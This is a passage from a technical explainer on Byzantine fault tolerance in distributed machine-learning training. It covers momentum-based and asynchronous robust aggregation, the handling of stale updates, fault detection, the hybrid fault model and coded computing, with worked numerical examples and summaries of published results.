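The proof assumes that all participants draw from the same data, and it begins by comparing two honest participants i and j. Their new gradients differ only by independent noise, which gives

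E‖mᵢ,ₜ − mⱼ,ₜ‖² ≤ β · E‖mᵢ,ₜ₋₁ − mⱼ,ₜ₋₁‖² + 2(1 − β)²σ².

The next step applies this inequality to round t − 1, then to round t − 2, and so on back to the start of training. The result is a bound on the squared distance between any two honest messages:

2σ²((1 − β) + βᵗ⁻¹).

Without momentum, the bound would be 2σ². With β = 0.9, it is almost ten times smaller after 50 rounds. A robust rule's squared error is at most a constant times f/n times this distance, so the bound on the error shrinks by the same factor. Averaging reduces noise but not the bias of a Byzantine participant that pushes steadily in one direction, so that bias becomes easier to detect.

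Averaging introduces error because old gradients were computed on earlier versions of the model. The proof limits this error by making the learning rate small whenever β is close to 1, so the model changes little over the period the average covers. With 1 − β of order 1/√T, the average squared gradient over the run is of order σ√((1 + f)/(nT)). This falls to zero as T grows, whereas a method without memory would keep a fixed error.

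The step of the argument that goes back to the start of training is valid only if the faulty set is fixed. The inequality for round t contains mᵢ,ₜ₋₁ and mⱼ,ₜ₋₁, so both participants must also have been honest in round t − 1 and in every round before it. If participant i computed a very wrong gradient in round 40, no bound holds for its average in round 41, even if its new gradient is perfect, so it must still be counted as Byzantine.

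### How long one bad update stays in the average

More momentum makes the error from a single fault smaller at first but longer-lasting. Suppose a participant should compute 1 in some coordinate but once computes 1,000 because of a units error. With β = 0.9, its average is at first too high by 99.9, and the error takes 66 rounds to fall below 0.1. With β = 0.99, the error starts at only 9.99 but takes about 460 rounds to fall below 0.1.

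How long a fault affects a participant's messages also depends on where it occurs. An error in the gradient enters the participant's stored average and stays there, while an error in transmission damages only one message. After repairing a participant, an operator can reset its average, but its updates will then be noisier for a while, as every participant's are at the start of training.

For faults in the gradient, the operator has to count every participant whose average still includes a recent error. The table shows this count for 20 participants, each with a 2% chance of a fault in each round.

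| Period | Expected number of participants with at least one fault |
|---|---|
| One round | 0.4 |
| 10 rounds, the main memory of β = 0.9 | 3.7 |
| 100 rounds, the main memory of β = 0.99 | 17.3 |
| 200 rounds | 19.6 |

For a system with 0.4 faults per round, a threshold of 3 is too low on average with β = 0.9, and no threshold would be high enough with β = 0.99. These periods are also too short for very large errors. If every fault were as large as the units error, we would expect 14.7 of the 20 averages to contain a fault from the last 66 rounds.

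Dorfman and colleagues construct an attack that exploits this memory. It works, for example, on 21 participants in three groups of seven. With β = 0.99, each group is faulty for about 33 rounds and then honest for about 67 while the other two take their turns. When a group's next turn comes, its averages still contain about half of the original error. Only a third of the participants are faulty at any moment, but every average sent contains some error from the attack. No robust rule can help, because the attacker can make the error arbitrarily large.

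In their simulation of this attack with three participants and β = 0.995, 45 changes in 3,000 rounds were enough to cause a lasting error, which grew with the strength of the attack. Accidental faults rarely follow such a schedule, and errors in random directions partly cancel. A faulty software release that reaches the machines group by group could come closer to this pattern.

In a further experiment, the researchers varied how often the faulty set changed. They used the trimmed mean to train a network to recognise handwritten digits with 17 participants, eight of which reversed the sign of their gradients. They drew a new set of eight at random every 5, 10, 20 or 100 rounds. Momentum with β = 0.99 failed even when the set changed only every 100 rounds, while β = 0.9 still worked well with a change every 20 rounds. This fits the length of each setting's memory. However, eight out of 17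 is the highest number of faults any robust rule can tolerate, and training might have tolerated faster changes with fewer faults.

### Keeping the history within one round

The method that Dorfman and colleagues propose, DynaBRO, reduces noise without carrying participants' old gradients into the next round. Each participant computes several gradients at the same θ, and a random draw decides how many: 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. If the draw gives 2ᴶ gradients, the server applies a robust rule three times. It obtains R₁ from one gradient per participant, R_half from each participant's average over half of its gradients, and R_full from the averages over all of them. It then updates the model with

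R₁ + 2ᴶ(R_full − R_half).

If 2ᴶ is greater than T, the server uses R₁ alone.

A correction based on 2ᴶ gradients occurs with probability 1/2ᴶ, and the factor 2ᴶ exactly cancels this probability in the average. In the average over the random draw, each R_half cancels the R_full of the next smaller size, leaving only the aggregate for the largest size. For T = 1,000, the estimate therefore equals, on average, a robust aggregate of 512 gradients per participant, although each participant computes at most about 15 gradients per round on average.

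If faults begin and end only between rounds, the faulty set can change completely every round without weakening the guarantee. This does not contradict the lower bound of Karimireddy and colleagues, because here each participant computes several gradients within each round, while the faulty set stays the same.

A participant can still become faulty halfway through a round and spoil some of its gradients. The server therefore checks whether R_full and R_half are further apart than honest noise could plausibly explain, and if so it uses only R₁. Let M be the number of rounds in which some participant changes between honest and faulty midway, and let V be the largest possible noise in an honest gradient. Apart from logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the loss, the average squared gradient is then at most of order

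V√((κ + 1/n)/T) + V²(κ + 1/n)M/T.

The method keeps its full speed as long as M is at most of order √T, and the error still goes to zero if M grows more slowly than T. Accidents at a constant rate will exceed these limits, though an attacker may have to stay within them. If each of 20 participants has a 2% chance of a fault in each round, about a third of rounds contain at least one fault. That is about 3,300 of 10,000 rounds, while √T is 100. If these faults begin partway through a round, the last term settles at about a third of V²(κ + 1/n), however long training continues. If each fault spoils everything a participant computes in its round, M stays at zero and the term disappears.

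DynaBRO also has stricter requirements than momentum. The noise must have a hard upper limit, not just a bounded variance, and faulty participants must be a minority in every round. One version works without a value for f̂, but the operator must know V, and that version tolerates fewer changes within rounds.

All participants must also draw from the same data. If hospitals have different patients, the honest hospitals' average loss, which training tries to minimize, changes whenever the faulty set does. Dorfman and colleagues leave this case open because their approach gives poor bounds for it. Moving faults are less harmful than permanent ones here in one respect, since a hospital that is faulty in 2% of rounds can still contribute its data in the other 98%.

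The experiment that most resembled ordinary breakdowns used 25 participants and small colour photographs. In each round, every participant had a 1% or 5% chance of becoming faulty for the next 10 or 50 rounds. With a 1% chance and 10-round faults, about a tenth of the participants were faulty in a typical round, and momentum with β = 0.9 did slightly better than the new method. With longer or more frequent faults, a third or more were faulty in a typical round, sometimes more than half, and the new method did much better than momentum. The faults were timed like accidents, but the faulty updates were a deliberate attack, and the researchers left out the check for changes within a round. For rare, short faults, the result gives an operator little reason to abandon moderate momentum.

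### Trusted data and repeated work

A server with some trustworthy data of its own can test each update as it arrives. *Bant*, a 2026 conference paper by Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, lets the honest and faulty sets change at every step and requires only one honest participant at each step. For each update, the server calculates how much a step in that direction would lower the loss on a small trial dataset. It gives more weight to updates that lower the loss more, and drops any that don't lower it, however well the participant behaved in the past. The weights also depend on earlier rounds, so that one unlucky batch does not ruin an honest participant's standing.

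The guarantee depends on how well the trial data represent the other participants' data. The error floor has one term that is roughly inversely proportional to the number of trial examples and another that grows with the differences between participants. In the earlier notation, B² can be at most about 1/12, far below its value of 1 in the earlier examples. A hospital with unusual patients could send a correct update that raises the trial loss, and the server would then discard it.

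The proof for Bant also requires a convex loss. A variant called AutoBant has a guarantee for non-convex losses, including those of neural networks. In each round, it searches for the combination of updates that gives the lowest trial loss, without using earlier weights.

Molodtsov and colleagues tested Bant and AutoBant on heart recordings from five hospitals, with 100 trial examples from a public dataset. They trained a neural network to detect atrial fibrillation and measured its F1 score, which is 1 if the model finds every case and raises no false alarms. When three of the five hospitals sent random gradients, Bant scored 0.81 and AutoBant 0.75, while a robust rule combined with nearest-neighbour mixing scored 0.15. When three hospitals trained on flipped labels, Bant scored 0.78 and AutoBant only 0.28. AutoBant was therefore less reliable in these tests, although its theorem is broader.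 The experiments varied the type of attack and the share of attackers, so the support for letting the faulty set change between rounds comes from the theorems.

If the server holds all the training data, it can instead give the same work to several participants and compare their answers. *Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training* (Konstantinidis, Vaswani and Ramamoorthy, 2022) describes a scheme called Aspis that does this and is intended for accidental errors as well as attacks. With seven participants, Aspis can split each batch into 35 parts and give each part to a different group of three, so any two participants share five parts. An honest participant can disagree with at most f others, so anyone who disagrees with more than f must be faulty.

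The scheme uses only each round's own evidence to find faults, so the faulty participants may change every round. It finds all of them if their faults are independent, as most accidental faults are, but attackers who coordinate can still corrupt parts of the batch. In this example, participants together do three times as much computation as they would without the checks. The scheme suits a company with its own data centre, but not hospitals that can't share their records.

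## Decide how to treat stale and late updates

A slow participant may compute a correct update but deliver it late. If the server has changed the model in the meantime, the update is stale, meaning it is the gradient at an older version of the model. The server can use stale updates, ignore them, or prevent them by making everyone wait for the slowest participant in each round.

### How far off a stale update can be

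Suppose participant i computed its gradient at θ_old, and the model has since taken τ steps to θ_now. Let Jᵢ be the participant's own loss. If its gradient changes by at most L per unit of movement, and every aggregated update has length at most u, then

‖∇Jᵢ(θ_old) − ∇Jᵢ(θ_now)‖ ≤ L‖θ_now − θ_old‖ ≤ Lγτu.

With L = 10, a learning rate γ of 0.01 and u = 1, each step adds at most 0.1 to the error. An update five steps old is therefore off by at most 0.5, and one 200 steps old by at most 20.

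Suppose the loss is 5θ², whose gradient is 10θ, and the server shortens every update to length 1. In 200 steps the model moves from θ = 3 to θ = 1, and the gradient falls from 30 to 10. A participant that still sends the stale gradient of 30 is off by 20.

Strictly speaking, every stale update fails the test for honest participants, because on average it equals the gradient at the wrong θ. But an operator can allow for a small error with a known limit. If every honest update is off by at most e, the output of a robust rule lies within

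√κ(G + e) + e

of the mean of the current honest gradients. The error enters twice because it can scatter the honest updates and also shift all of them in the same direction. For 20 participants, f = 3, the trimmed mean and G = 1, this distance is 1.2 without staleness, 2.4 with updates up to five steps old, and 46 with updates up to 200 steps old.

If only one participant is stale, the operator can use the earlier comparison for odd participants. In that comparison, it was better to count a participant as honest as long as its gradient was less than about 3.7 times the usual spread from the mean of the others. Suppose that spread is 1, a fresh gradient from the participant would be 1 from the mean, and each step of staleness adds at most 0.1. After five steps the distance is at most 1.5, so the participant can still count as honest. After 200 steps it could be 21, so the participant should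 count toward f. The switch comes at about 27 steps, when the distance could reach 3.7.

These are worst cases. If the server keeps old versions of the model, it can measure how far the model has actually moved. If 200 steps mostly cancel and leave the model only 0.1 from where it was, the error is at most 1. L is rarely known for neural networks, so any age limit is an estimate.

*Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning* (Yang and Li, 2020) calls a participant heavily delayed if its update is older than a chosen number of steps. Its convergence theorems require that heavily delayed and Byzantine participants together number at most r. An operator who expects three Byzantine participants and two heavily delayed ones therefore needs r = 5. *Asynchronous Byzantine Machine Learning (the case of SGD)* (Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2018) also lists "a stale local view of a model"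 among the causes of Byzantine behaviour.

### The price of not waiting

The server can avoid stale updates by using only replies for the current model and moving on before everyone has answered. Suppose that, of *n* participants, up to *a* are Byzantine and up to *s* honest ones are slow. Without a reliable timeout, the server can't tell a slow participant from one that will never reply. All *a* + *s* may be silent, so the server can safely wait for at most *n* − *a* − *s* replies.

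But the Byzantine participants may also reply at once. In that case all the missing replies belong to honest participants, and a of the n − s − a replies that the server has received may be hostile. The earlier argument for an honest majority now applies to these replies alone, which gives

n − s − a > 2a, or n > 3a + s.

The table shows the result for 20 participants.

| Slow honest participants, s | Largest possible a | Replies to wait for |
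|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 14 |
| 2 | 5 | 13 |
| 5 | 4 | 11 |
| 8 | 3 | 9 |

If all 20 participants were certain to reply, the limit would be nine. Tolerating one more Byzantine participant raises the required n by three, while tolerating one more slow honest participant raises it by one.

Fewer replies also weaken the guarantee when the number of faults is below the limit. With a = 3, the lowest possible κ is 0.21 if all 20 participants reply, but 0.5 if s = 5 and the server waits for 12 replies.

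*Impact of redundancy in resilient distributed optimization and learning* (Liu, Gupta and Vaidya, 2022) gives the condition n > 2f + r, where f is the number of Byzantine participants and r is the number of slow ones. The server waits for n − r replies, so it waits forever if more than r participants never reply. To prevent this, r must count silent Byzantine participants as well as slow honest ones. Setting f = a and r = s + a gives n > 3a + s again, so this condition tolerates no more faults than the earlier one.

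*dSTAR*, by Yan, Chaudhari and Kleinrock, also collects gradients only from the first k participants to respond and filters them by their deviation from a median.

### What the server loses by ignoring slow participants

Slow participants may hold different data from fast ones. Suppose 15 new phones and five old ones train a model with one parameter, θ. Each phone's loss is the squared distance from its best value of θ, which is 0 for the new phones and 1 for the old ones. The average loss over all 20 phones is lowest at θ = 0.25. If the server always uses the first 15 replies and the old phones always reply last, training ends at θ = 0 no matter how many rounds it runs, even though every phone is honest.

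If a different random group of five were late in each round, every phone would take part in three-quarters of the rounds, and the updates would be correct on average. The bias arises because the same phones are always slow and their data differ from the others'.

Liu and colleagues measure how much such omissions can matter. They compare the best model for any n − f participants with the best model for those left after up to f + r of that group are removed. If the two models are never more than ε apart, the participants' losses have what they call (f, r; ε)-redundancy. In the phone example, f = 0, r = 5 and ε = 0.25. If every phone had the same mix of data, ε would be close to zero.

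In each round of the method, the server waits for n − r gradients, discards the f with the largest norms and takes a step against the sum of the others. Liu and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients, the model ends up within a distance proportional to ε of the best model for the honest participants. Their bound can be loose. In the phone example, even their tighter version for f = 0 allows an error of 3.3, while the real error is 0.25.

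The theorem also tolerates far fewer slow participants than n > 2f + r suggests. It requires strongly convex losses and

n − f > 2(f + r)L/μ,

where μ is the smallest curvature of the honest participants' average loss. Since L/μ is at least 1, a system with 20 participants and f = 3 can have at most five slow participants. If L/μ = 2, it can have only one. For noisy gradients the theorem adds the requirement n ≥ 2f + 3r, which limits r to four here.

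Liu and colleagues went beyond these limits in their experiments. They trained a neural network on three sets of small images with 20 participants, three of them Byzantine, and ignored the last 0, 1, 3, 5 or 10 replies in each round. The Byzantine participants either reversed their gradients or flipped their labels. Accuracy after a given number of rounds was close to that of the version that waited for every reply, and communication took less time as more replies were ignored.

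Each participant held images from only two of the ten classes, but each class appeared at four participants, and which participants were late varied randomly from round to round. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about old phones that are always slow and hold data that nobody else has.

Even if the server waits for every phone, a robust rule can drop part of an honest minority. If all 20 reply and the trimmed mean uses f̂ = 3, training ends at about 0.14 instead of 0.25.

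### Filtering updates one at a time

In asynchronous training, the server changes the model as soon as any update arrives and immediately sends the new version back to that participant. No participant waits for the others, but fast participants have more influence. If one of 20 participants sends 100 updates for every one that each of the others sends, it supplies 84% of all updates.

Limiting the number of Byzantine participants is not enough when honest participants may be delayed indefinitely. Damaskinos and colleagues prove that, under such delays, no method can tolerate even one Byzantine participant if it accepts any number of updates in a row from the same participant. The Byzantine participant could then supply every update the server uses.

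Their own method, Kardam, was the first asynchronous one with a proof of Byzantine tolerance. It handles each update in three stages:

- **A test of how fast the gradient changes.** The server divides the difference between the new gradient and the last one it used by the distance the model has just moved. It compares the result with similar ratios for each participant's own successive gradients, and rejects the update if its ratio would be among the highest f of n.
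- **A limit on frequent senders.** The server rejects the update if any f participants would account for more than f of the last 2f + 1 accepted updates. With f = 3, at least four of any seven consecutive accepted updates are then honest.
- **A penalty for age.** The server multiplies the update by a factor that shrinks with its age, such as e^(−0.2τ). An update that is five steps old keeps 37% of its weight, and one that is 200 steps old keeps practically none.

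The proof requires n > 3f + 1, so 20 participants can include at most six Byzantine ones. It also requires all honest participants to draw from the same data.

The age penalty helps even when no participant is faulty. In a test on small colour photographs with only honest participants and updates about 12 steps old on average, asynchronous training diverged without the penalty.

The first test is harder on honest participants because, as Damaskinos and colleagues acknowledge, it rejects correct updates from those that are unusually slow or fast. With ten honest participants and f = 3, Kardam discarded 20% to 28% of all updates, depending on the age penalty. It would have discarded more with a higher f. When three of the ten sent gradients that were reversed and ten times too long, Kardam filtered out all of them. That fault was easy to spot, however, and Yang and Li cite later work in which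 Kardam rejected most correct gradients while filtering out an attack.

*Zeno++* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) instead tests each update against a small trusted dataset at the server. The server computes its own gradient v on these data from time to time. When an update arrives, the server rescales it to the length of v and estimates how much a step along it would lower the loss on the trusted data. Since all rescaled updates have the same length, the server in effect accepts those whose angle to v is small enough.

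This test suits stale updates well. In the example with the loss 5θ², the old gradient of 30 points in the right direction but has the wrong length, which rescaling corrects. If the model had passed the minimum in the meantime, the old gradient would point the wrong way and the server would reject it.

Zeno++ sets no limit on the age of updates or on the number of Byzantine participants, so the operator doesn't need a value for f. As with Bant, the guarantee depends on how closely the trusted data match the participants' data. The theorem also counts only accepted updates, so it doesn't bound how long the server must wait for them.

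### Comparing updates from several participants

Yang and Li's method, buffered asynchronous training, needs no trusted data. The server keeps B buffers, assigns each participant to one, and averages the updates that reach each buffer. As soon as every buffer contains at least one update, the server applies a robust rule to the B averages, changes the model and empties the buffers, while participants keep working throughout.

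A participant that sends thousands of updates can spoil only its own buffer. For the median, Yang and Li suggest B = 2r + 1 buffers, where r is the number of bad participants. With r = 5, there are 11 buffers, and the bad participants can spoil at most five of the 11 averages. More buffers tolerate more faults but take longer to fill.

A buffer with only unresponsive participants would hold up the whole system. To prevent this, if the server has not changed the model for a set time, it empties the buffers and divides the participants that have recently replied evenly among them. This keeps training going after a crash, but the server loses the updates it had collected. In a fault-free test with 30 participants, the method converged about as fast as ordinary asynchronous training and was slightly less accurate.

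Dahan and Levy (2025), in *Weight for Robustness*, apply the threshold to updates instead of participants, requiring that Byzantine participants supply less than half of all updates at every point in training. The server stores the latest message from each participant and weights it by the number of updates that participant has sent. Whenever a new message arrives, it applies a weighted robust rule to all the stored messages.

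Suppose five participants have sent 60, 20, 10, 5 and 5 updates, and a weighted median weights each by its number of updates. It can tolerate the last three being Byzantine, although they are a majority, because they have 20% of the weight, but it has no guarantee if the first is Byzantine, because that participant has 60%. An operator who uses this method must therefore estimate the share of updates that could be faulty. A machine whose computation fails at once and returns zeros could become the fastest participant and so gain the most weight.

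The weights reflect how reliable the messages are. Each participant sends a form of momentum that averages all its past gradients, which becomes less noisy as the participant sends more updates. To keep the old gradients from becoming stale, the participant computes each new batch's gradient at the last two model versions it received and uses the difference to correct its average. This lets the error fall to zero as training continues, which Dahan and Levy say no earlier asynchronous method with Byzantine participants could guarantee.

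As with ordinary momentum, the effects of temporary faults persist. An error in a participant's 100th message is still a tenth of its original size in the 1,000th. The theorem assumes that the loss is convex, that data distributions are identical, and that the same participants remain honest throughout. It also assumes that each participant's delay stays within a fixed factor K of its own minimum. A participant that usually takes 10 steps and once takes 200 requires K = 20, and part of the noise term in the bound grows with K².

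Weighted rules were consistently more accurate than unweighted ones in experiments where eight of the 17 participants were Byzantine and supplied 30% or 40% of the updates. But if participants have different data, the weights bring back the bias against slow devices. If each of the 15 new phones sends four updates for every one from an old phone, the old phones have 7.7% of the weight instead of 25%.

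### Reducing the weight of repeated updates

An attacker can decide how often to send updates, so an assumed limit on the share of faulty updates may be hard to justify. *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling* (Otsuka, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. Its method, Throttle, gives a participant's first update in a round a weight of 1/n and later ones weights of 1/q, 1/q², 1/q³ and so on, for some q > 1. The participant's total weight in the round is then at most 1/n + 1/(q − 1), however many updates it sends. With 20 participants and q = 11, that is 0.15.

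The server also limits the length of repeated updates and how far each first update can pull the model from a reference direction. The round ends once every participant has replied. The server then discards all computations in progress, and everyone restarts from the same model.

A larger q makes training safer but slower. The error bound contains a term of order at most C²f²/(q − 1)², where C is the largest possible length of an honest gradient. With three Byzantine participants (f = 3), f²/(q − 1)² is 9 at q = 2 and 0.09 at q = 11. But when q is large, repeated updates contribute almost nothing, so training is nearly as slow as if the server waited for everyone.

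The rule for ending a round is a serious weakness where crashes are likely. If one participant never replies, the round never ends, and the other participants' updates soon have almost no weight. An operator would need a reliable way to remove crashed participants. The theory also assumes that all participants have the same data.

Otsuka and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits with 25 participants, five of them Byzantine. Throttle remained accurate in tests where the Byzantine participants sent up to 94% of all updates, but it reached only about 60% accuracy under an attack that sends a reversed copy of the honest average. The momentum version of Yang and Li's method reached 96%, and Dahan and Levy's method reached 94%. Otsuka and colleagues expect momentum to narrow the gap but have not tested this.

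Throttle also did well without Byzantine participants. On a least-squares problem with 40 participants, it came closer to the best solution than ordinary asynchronous training, even when one participant paused after every gradient for 100 times as long as it took to compute. Each method computed the same number of gradients, so the comparison doesn't show how much time Throttle saves.

### When the reported version is wrong

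In Kardam, each participant reports which version of the model it used, so an attacker can avoid the penalty for stale updates by claiming to have used the newest version. Yang and Li define delay using the server's own record of when it last sent the model to that participant, so the participant cannot misreport it.

The record shows which version of the model a client received but not which one it used. Suppose a caching bug makes a client compute every gradient on a model from 200 steps ago, while the record shows a delay of five steps. With the numbers from the opening example, the client's error could reach 20, but the operator has allowed for only 0.5. The client therefore counts toward f, although its arithmetic is correct and its owner is honest.

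Participants can also misreport who they are. Xie and colleagues point out that a Byzantine participant could defeat Kardam's limit on frequent senders by sending updates under other participants' identities. This would also work against buffers, weights based on update counts, and Throttle's reduced weights. A company or a group of hospitals can prevent it by authenticating every connection, but that is harder in an open network where anyone can register new devices. Neither kind of misreporting affects Zeno++, because its test uses only the update and the trusted data.

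## Detect faults so that they cost less

Some faulty updates are easy to detect, for example when a reply never arrives, contains a value that isn't a number, or differs from a second computation of the same gradient. The server can discard these updates, so a detected fault uses up less of the system's fault tolerance than an undetected one.

### Why a discarded fault costs half as much

Suppose that a participants send arbitrary updates that the server can't recognise as faulty, and c others have faults that it detects. The server discards those c updates and applies a robust rule to the remaining n − c. The argument for an honest majority now concerns only these inputs, so it requires

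n − c > 2a, or n > 2a + c.

If the server kept the c faulty updates, it would need n > 2(a + c). Each hidden fault adds two to the number of participants required, the faulty one and an honest one to balance it, while a discarded fault adds only one.

Detection also improves the guarantee when the number of faults is below the limit. For 20 participants, including three attackers and five with accidental faults, the table applies two values of κ from Allouah and colleagues to the inputs that remain after detection: the lower bound, f/(n − 2f), and the value they proved for the trimmed mean.

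| Accidents detected | Inputs left | Hidden faults among them | Lowest κ possible | Proved κ, trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 8 | 2.0 | 36 |
| 2 | 18 | 6 | 1.0 | 12 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 0.50 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 15 | 3 | 0.33 | 2.7 |

To gain this benefit, the server has to lower f̂ as it discards updates. It can start from f̂ = 8 and subtract one for each discarded update, but only if every discarded update was faulty. Suppose it discards four faulty updates and one honest one. Subtracting five would give f̂ = 3, which is too low because four hidden faults remain among the 15 inputs. In general, the condition is n > 2u + d, where u is the number of hidden faults and d is the number of discarded updates, whether faulty or honest.

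Discarding an update also means leaving it out of the count when averaging. Some federated-learning software replaces a suspicious update with zeros by default, which keeps a wrong value among the inputs. Suppose four participants send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, and a fifth sends 1,000. Discarding the fifth value gives an average of 1.0, while replacing it with zero gives 0.8.

A deadline lets the server treat missing replies as detected faults. Without one, the limit for s slow honest participants was n > 3a + s. With a deadline, the server can use every reply that arrives in time and count the slow participants in c. For 20 participants, five of them slow, the largest possible number of attackers rises from four to seven. An attacker that stays silent until the deadline only removes its own update.

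### The mixed-fault model

The idea of weighting faults differently comes from the design of computers that must keep working when parts fail, such as flight-control computers. Tolerating Byzantine faults requires more than two-thirds of the processors to work correctly, so four processors tolerate one fault. Adding a fifth and sixth adds hardware that can break without increasing the number of faults tolerated.

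In 1988, Thambidurai and Park proposed a model with three classes of fault:

- A **benign** fault produces a missing or visibly bad value, which every correct receiver can recognise.
- A **symmetric** fault produces a plausible wrong value, the same for every receiver.
- An **asymmetric** fault may produce different values for different receivers.

They claimed that an algorithm could tolerate a asymmetric, s symmetric and b benign faults together if

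n > 2a + 2s + b + m and m ≥ a,

where m is the number of rounds in which processors relay what they have heard. Six processors could then tolerate one asymmetric fault together with two benign ones, or two symmetric faults.

With a trusted server, each update has only one receiver, so every hidden fault is symmetric and nobody needs to relay anything. With a = 0 and m = 0, the bound becomes n > 2s + b, which is the trusted-server rule in different notation.

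Agreement is harder without a server because processors must also check what others received. Suppose processor P should send the same number to Q and R, and one of the three is faulty. Q receives "1" from P, but R reports receiving "0". Either R is misreporting P's message or P sent them different numbers, and Q can't determine which.

If P is correct, Q must settle on 1. By the same reasoning, if R received "0" from P and "1" from Q, R must settle on 0, in case P is correct and Q is faulty. But if P is faulty, Q and R are both correct and settle on different answers. Three processors therefore can't tolerate one fault, although three participants with a trusted server can.

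More relay rounds resolve such conflicts if there are enough processors, but each asymmetric fault requires one more round, and each round raises the bound by one. With m = a, the condition is n > 3a + 2s + b. *Approximate Agreement under Mobile Byzantine Faults* (2016) cites the same condition for a family of algorithms that require processors to agree only approximately. In these algorithms, each processor discards some of the values it receives and averages a selection of the rest.

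With 20 participants, including three attackers, this condition allows up to five symmetric accidents or ten benign ones. With a trusted server, the system could tolerate up to six hidden accidents or 13 detected ones.

### How an error signal broke a published algorithm

Thambidurai and Park's algorithm was wrong, although they had published a proof of its correctness. Lincoln and Rushby found the flaw while trying to check the proof by computer (*A Formally Verified Algorithm for Interactive Consistency Under a Hybrid Fault Model*, 1993).

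In the original algorithm, a processor that receives no value or a visibly bad one records E, for "error", and passes E on to the others. Each processor then takes a majority vote, leaving out every E. Suppose there are five processors, of which the sender has a benign fault, one receiver is Byzantine and the other three are correct. The bound requires more than four processors, so the algorithm should work.

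The three correct receivers get nothing usable from the sender, so they report "E" to one another. The Byzantine receiver sends each of them a different number. The vote leaves out every E, so each correct receiver is left with only the Byzantine receiver's number, and all three adopt different values. More processors wouldn't help, since the additional correct ones would also report E.

The algorithm used E both for a bad message and for a correct report about a bad message. Lincoln and Rushby first tried simple repairs, which also failed, and they wrote convincing informal proofs for incorrect versions. Their final algorithm marks each report, so that "I received an error" counts in the vote while a missing report does not. They proved it correct using a program that checks every step of the proof, and the algorithm's fault tolerance matches the bound that Thambidurai and Park had claimed.

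A learning system with several levels of servers could make the same mistake by treating a regional server as faulty when it correctly reports that one hospital sent no update. The central server should leave out only that hospital's update.

A fault that one receiver detects easily may look different to another. Lincoln and Rushby count a processor that crashes halfway through sending as Byzantine, because some receivers have its correct value and others have nothing. A trusted server also avoids this difficulty if it discards incomplete updates.

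### The same weights in coded computing

If the server can share the training data among participants, it can give them overlapping work and recover the exact answer in spite of faults. Yu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Lagrange Coded Computing*, describe a method for calculations that consist only of additions and multiplications, in other words polynomials. In the notation used here, their condition is

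n ≥ (K + T − 1)D + c + 2a + 1.

The server splits the data into *K* pieces and needs the value of a polynomial of degree *D* on each. Up to *c* participants may never reply, and up to *a* may send arbitrary replies. The data remain secret even if any *T* participants pool what they know. Tolerating each missing reply requires one additional participant, and tolerating each wrong reply requires two.

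Suppose, for example, that the server wants the squares of 3 and 5 and doesn't need to keep them secret. Here K = 2, D = 2 and T = 0, so the server needs six participants to tolerate one missing and one wrong reply. The server uses the line 2z + 1, which equals 3 at z = 1 and 5 at z = 2. It sends participant z the number 2z + 1, and each participant squares its number.

| Participant | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
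|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number received | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| Correct reply | 9 | 25 | 49 | 81 | 121 | 169 |
| Actual reply | 9 | 25 | 49 | 90 | 121 | none |

All correct replies lie on one quadratic curve, (2z + 1)². Two different quadratic curves can meet at no more than two points, so any other quadratic curve fits at most three replies, two correct ones and the wrong one. The right curve fits four, so the server can find it and read off 9 and 25 at z = 1 and z = 2. This would work even if participant 1 had sent the wrong reply.

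A missing reply takes one point away from the right curve. A wrong reply does the same and adds a point to a wrong curve, so it does twice the damage.

The restriction to polynomials rules out most neural networks unless the operator approximates their gradients. Least-squares regression qualifies because its gradient is a quadratic function of the data. In tests of least-squares regression with 40 participants on Amazon's cloud, the method ran 6.8 to 13.4 times as fast as the same training without coding. The tests included slow participants but no malicious ones.

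### Copies of each gradient

Repeating whole gradient computations works for any model. *Gradient Coding* (Tandon, Lei and colleagues, 2016) shows that tolerating s stragglers takes s + 1 copies of each piece of data, because with only s copies, all the participants holding a given piece might be slow.

Their smallest example has three participants, three pieces of data with gradients g₁, g₂ and g₃, and one possible straggler. Each participant computes two of the gradients and sends one combination of them:

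- Participant 1 sends g₁/2 + g₂.
- Participant 2 sends g₂ − g₃.
- Participant 3 sends g₁/2 + g₃.

The server can compute the full sum from any two messages. If participant 3 is late, for example, the server doubles the first message and subtracts the second. Nobody needs to know in advance who will be slow. This also avoids the bias caused by ignoring slow participants.

Tolerating wrong replies takes more copies of each computation than tolerating missing ones. *DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) proves that exact recovery takes 2s + 1 copies when s participants may send anything. With only 2s copies, s false answers could tie with s correct ones. In the simplest version of DRACO, groups of 2s + 1 participants do identical work and the server takes a majority vote in each group.

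If some faults are detectable, the same vote needs 2a + c + 1 copies. With three attackers and five hidden accidents, it needs 17 copies of every gradient, but only 12 if the five accidents are missing replies. Both numbers are high because they cover the case where all eight faults affect the same piece of data.

DRACO returns exactly the model that training without faults would have produced, so it has no error floor, however different the pieces of data are. But to tolerate s attackers, every participant must do 2s + 1 times as much work. Tolerating each additional attacker requires computing every gradient two more times, whereas Lagrange coding requires adding two participants.

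A server can use fewer copies if it does some of the computing itself. *Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding through Local Gradient Computations* (Hofmeister, Maßny and colleagues, 2024) needs only s + 1. If two participants disagree about the sum of eight gradients, the server asks both for the sum of the first four. Their answers show which half they disagree about, and the server keeps halving until it reaches a single gradient. It then computes that gradient itself, which exposes at least one of the two as faulty.

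For s = 3, four copies are enough if the server computes up to three gradients per round. With five copies it needs to compute only one, and with seven, none. *List-Decodable Coded Computing* (Soleymani, Ali and colleagues, 2021) finds a similar reduction for Lagrange coding, where a small amount of computation by the server can lower the number of extra participants needed for each wrong reply from two to almost one.

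These exact methods require honest participants to produce identical answers. Different chips can round the same calculation differently, so an operator must either use identical hardware and software or accept small differences. *VeriLLM* (2025), on checking the outputs of finished language models, reports that these differences are small enough to distinguish from cheating, with checks that add about 1% to the cost. That result doesn't cover training, where small differences can build up over many steps.

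### Simple checks on each update

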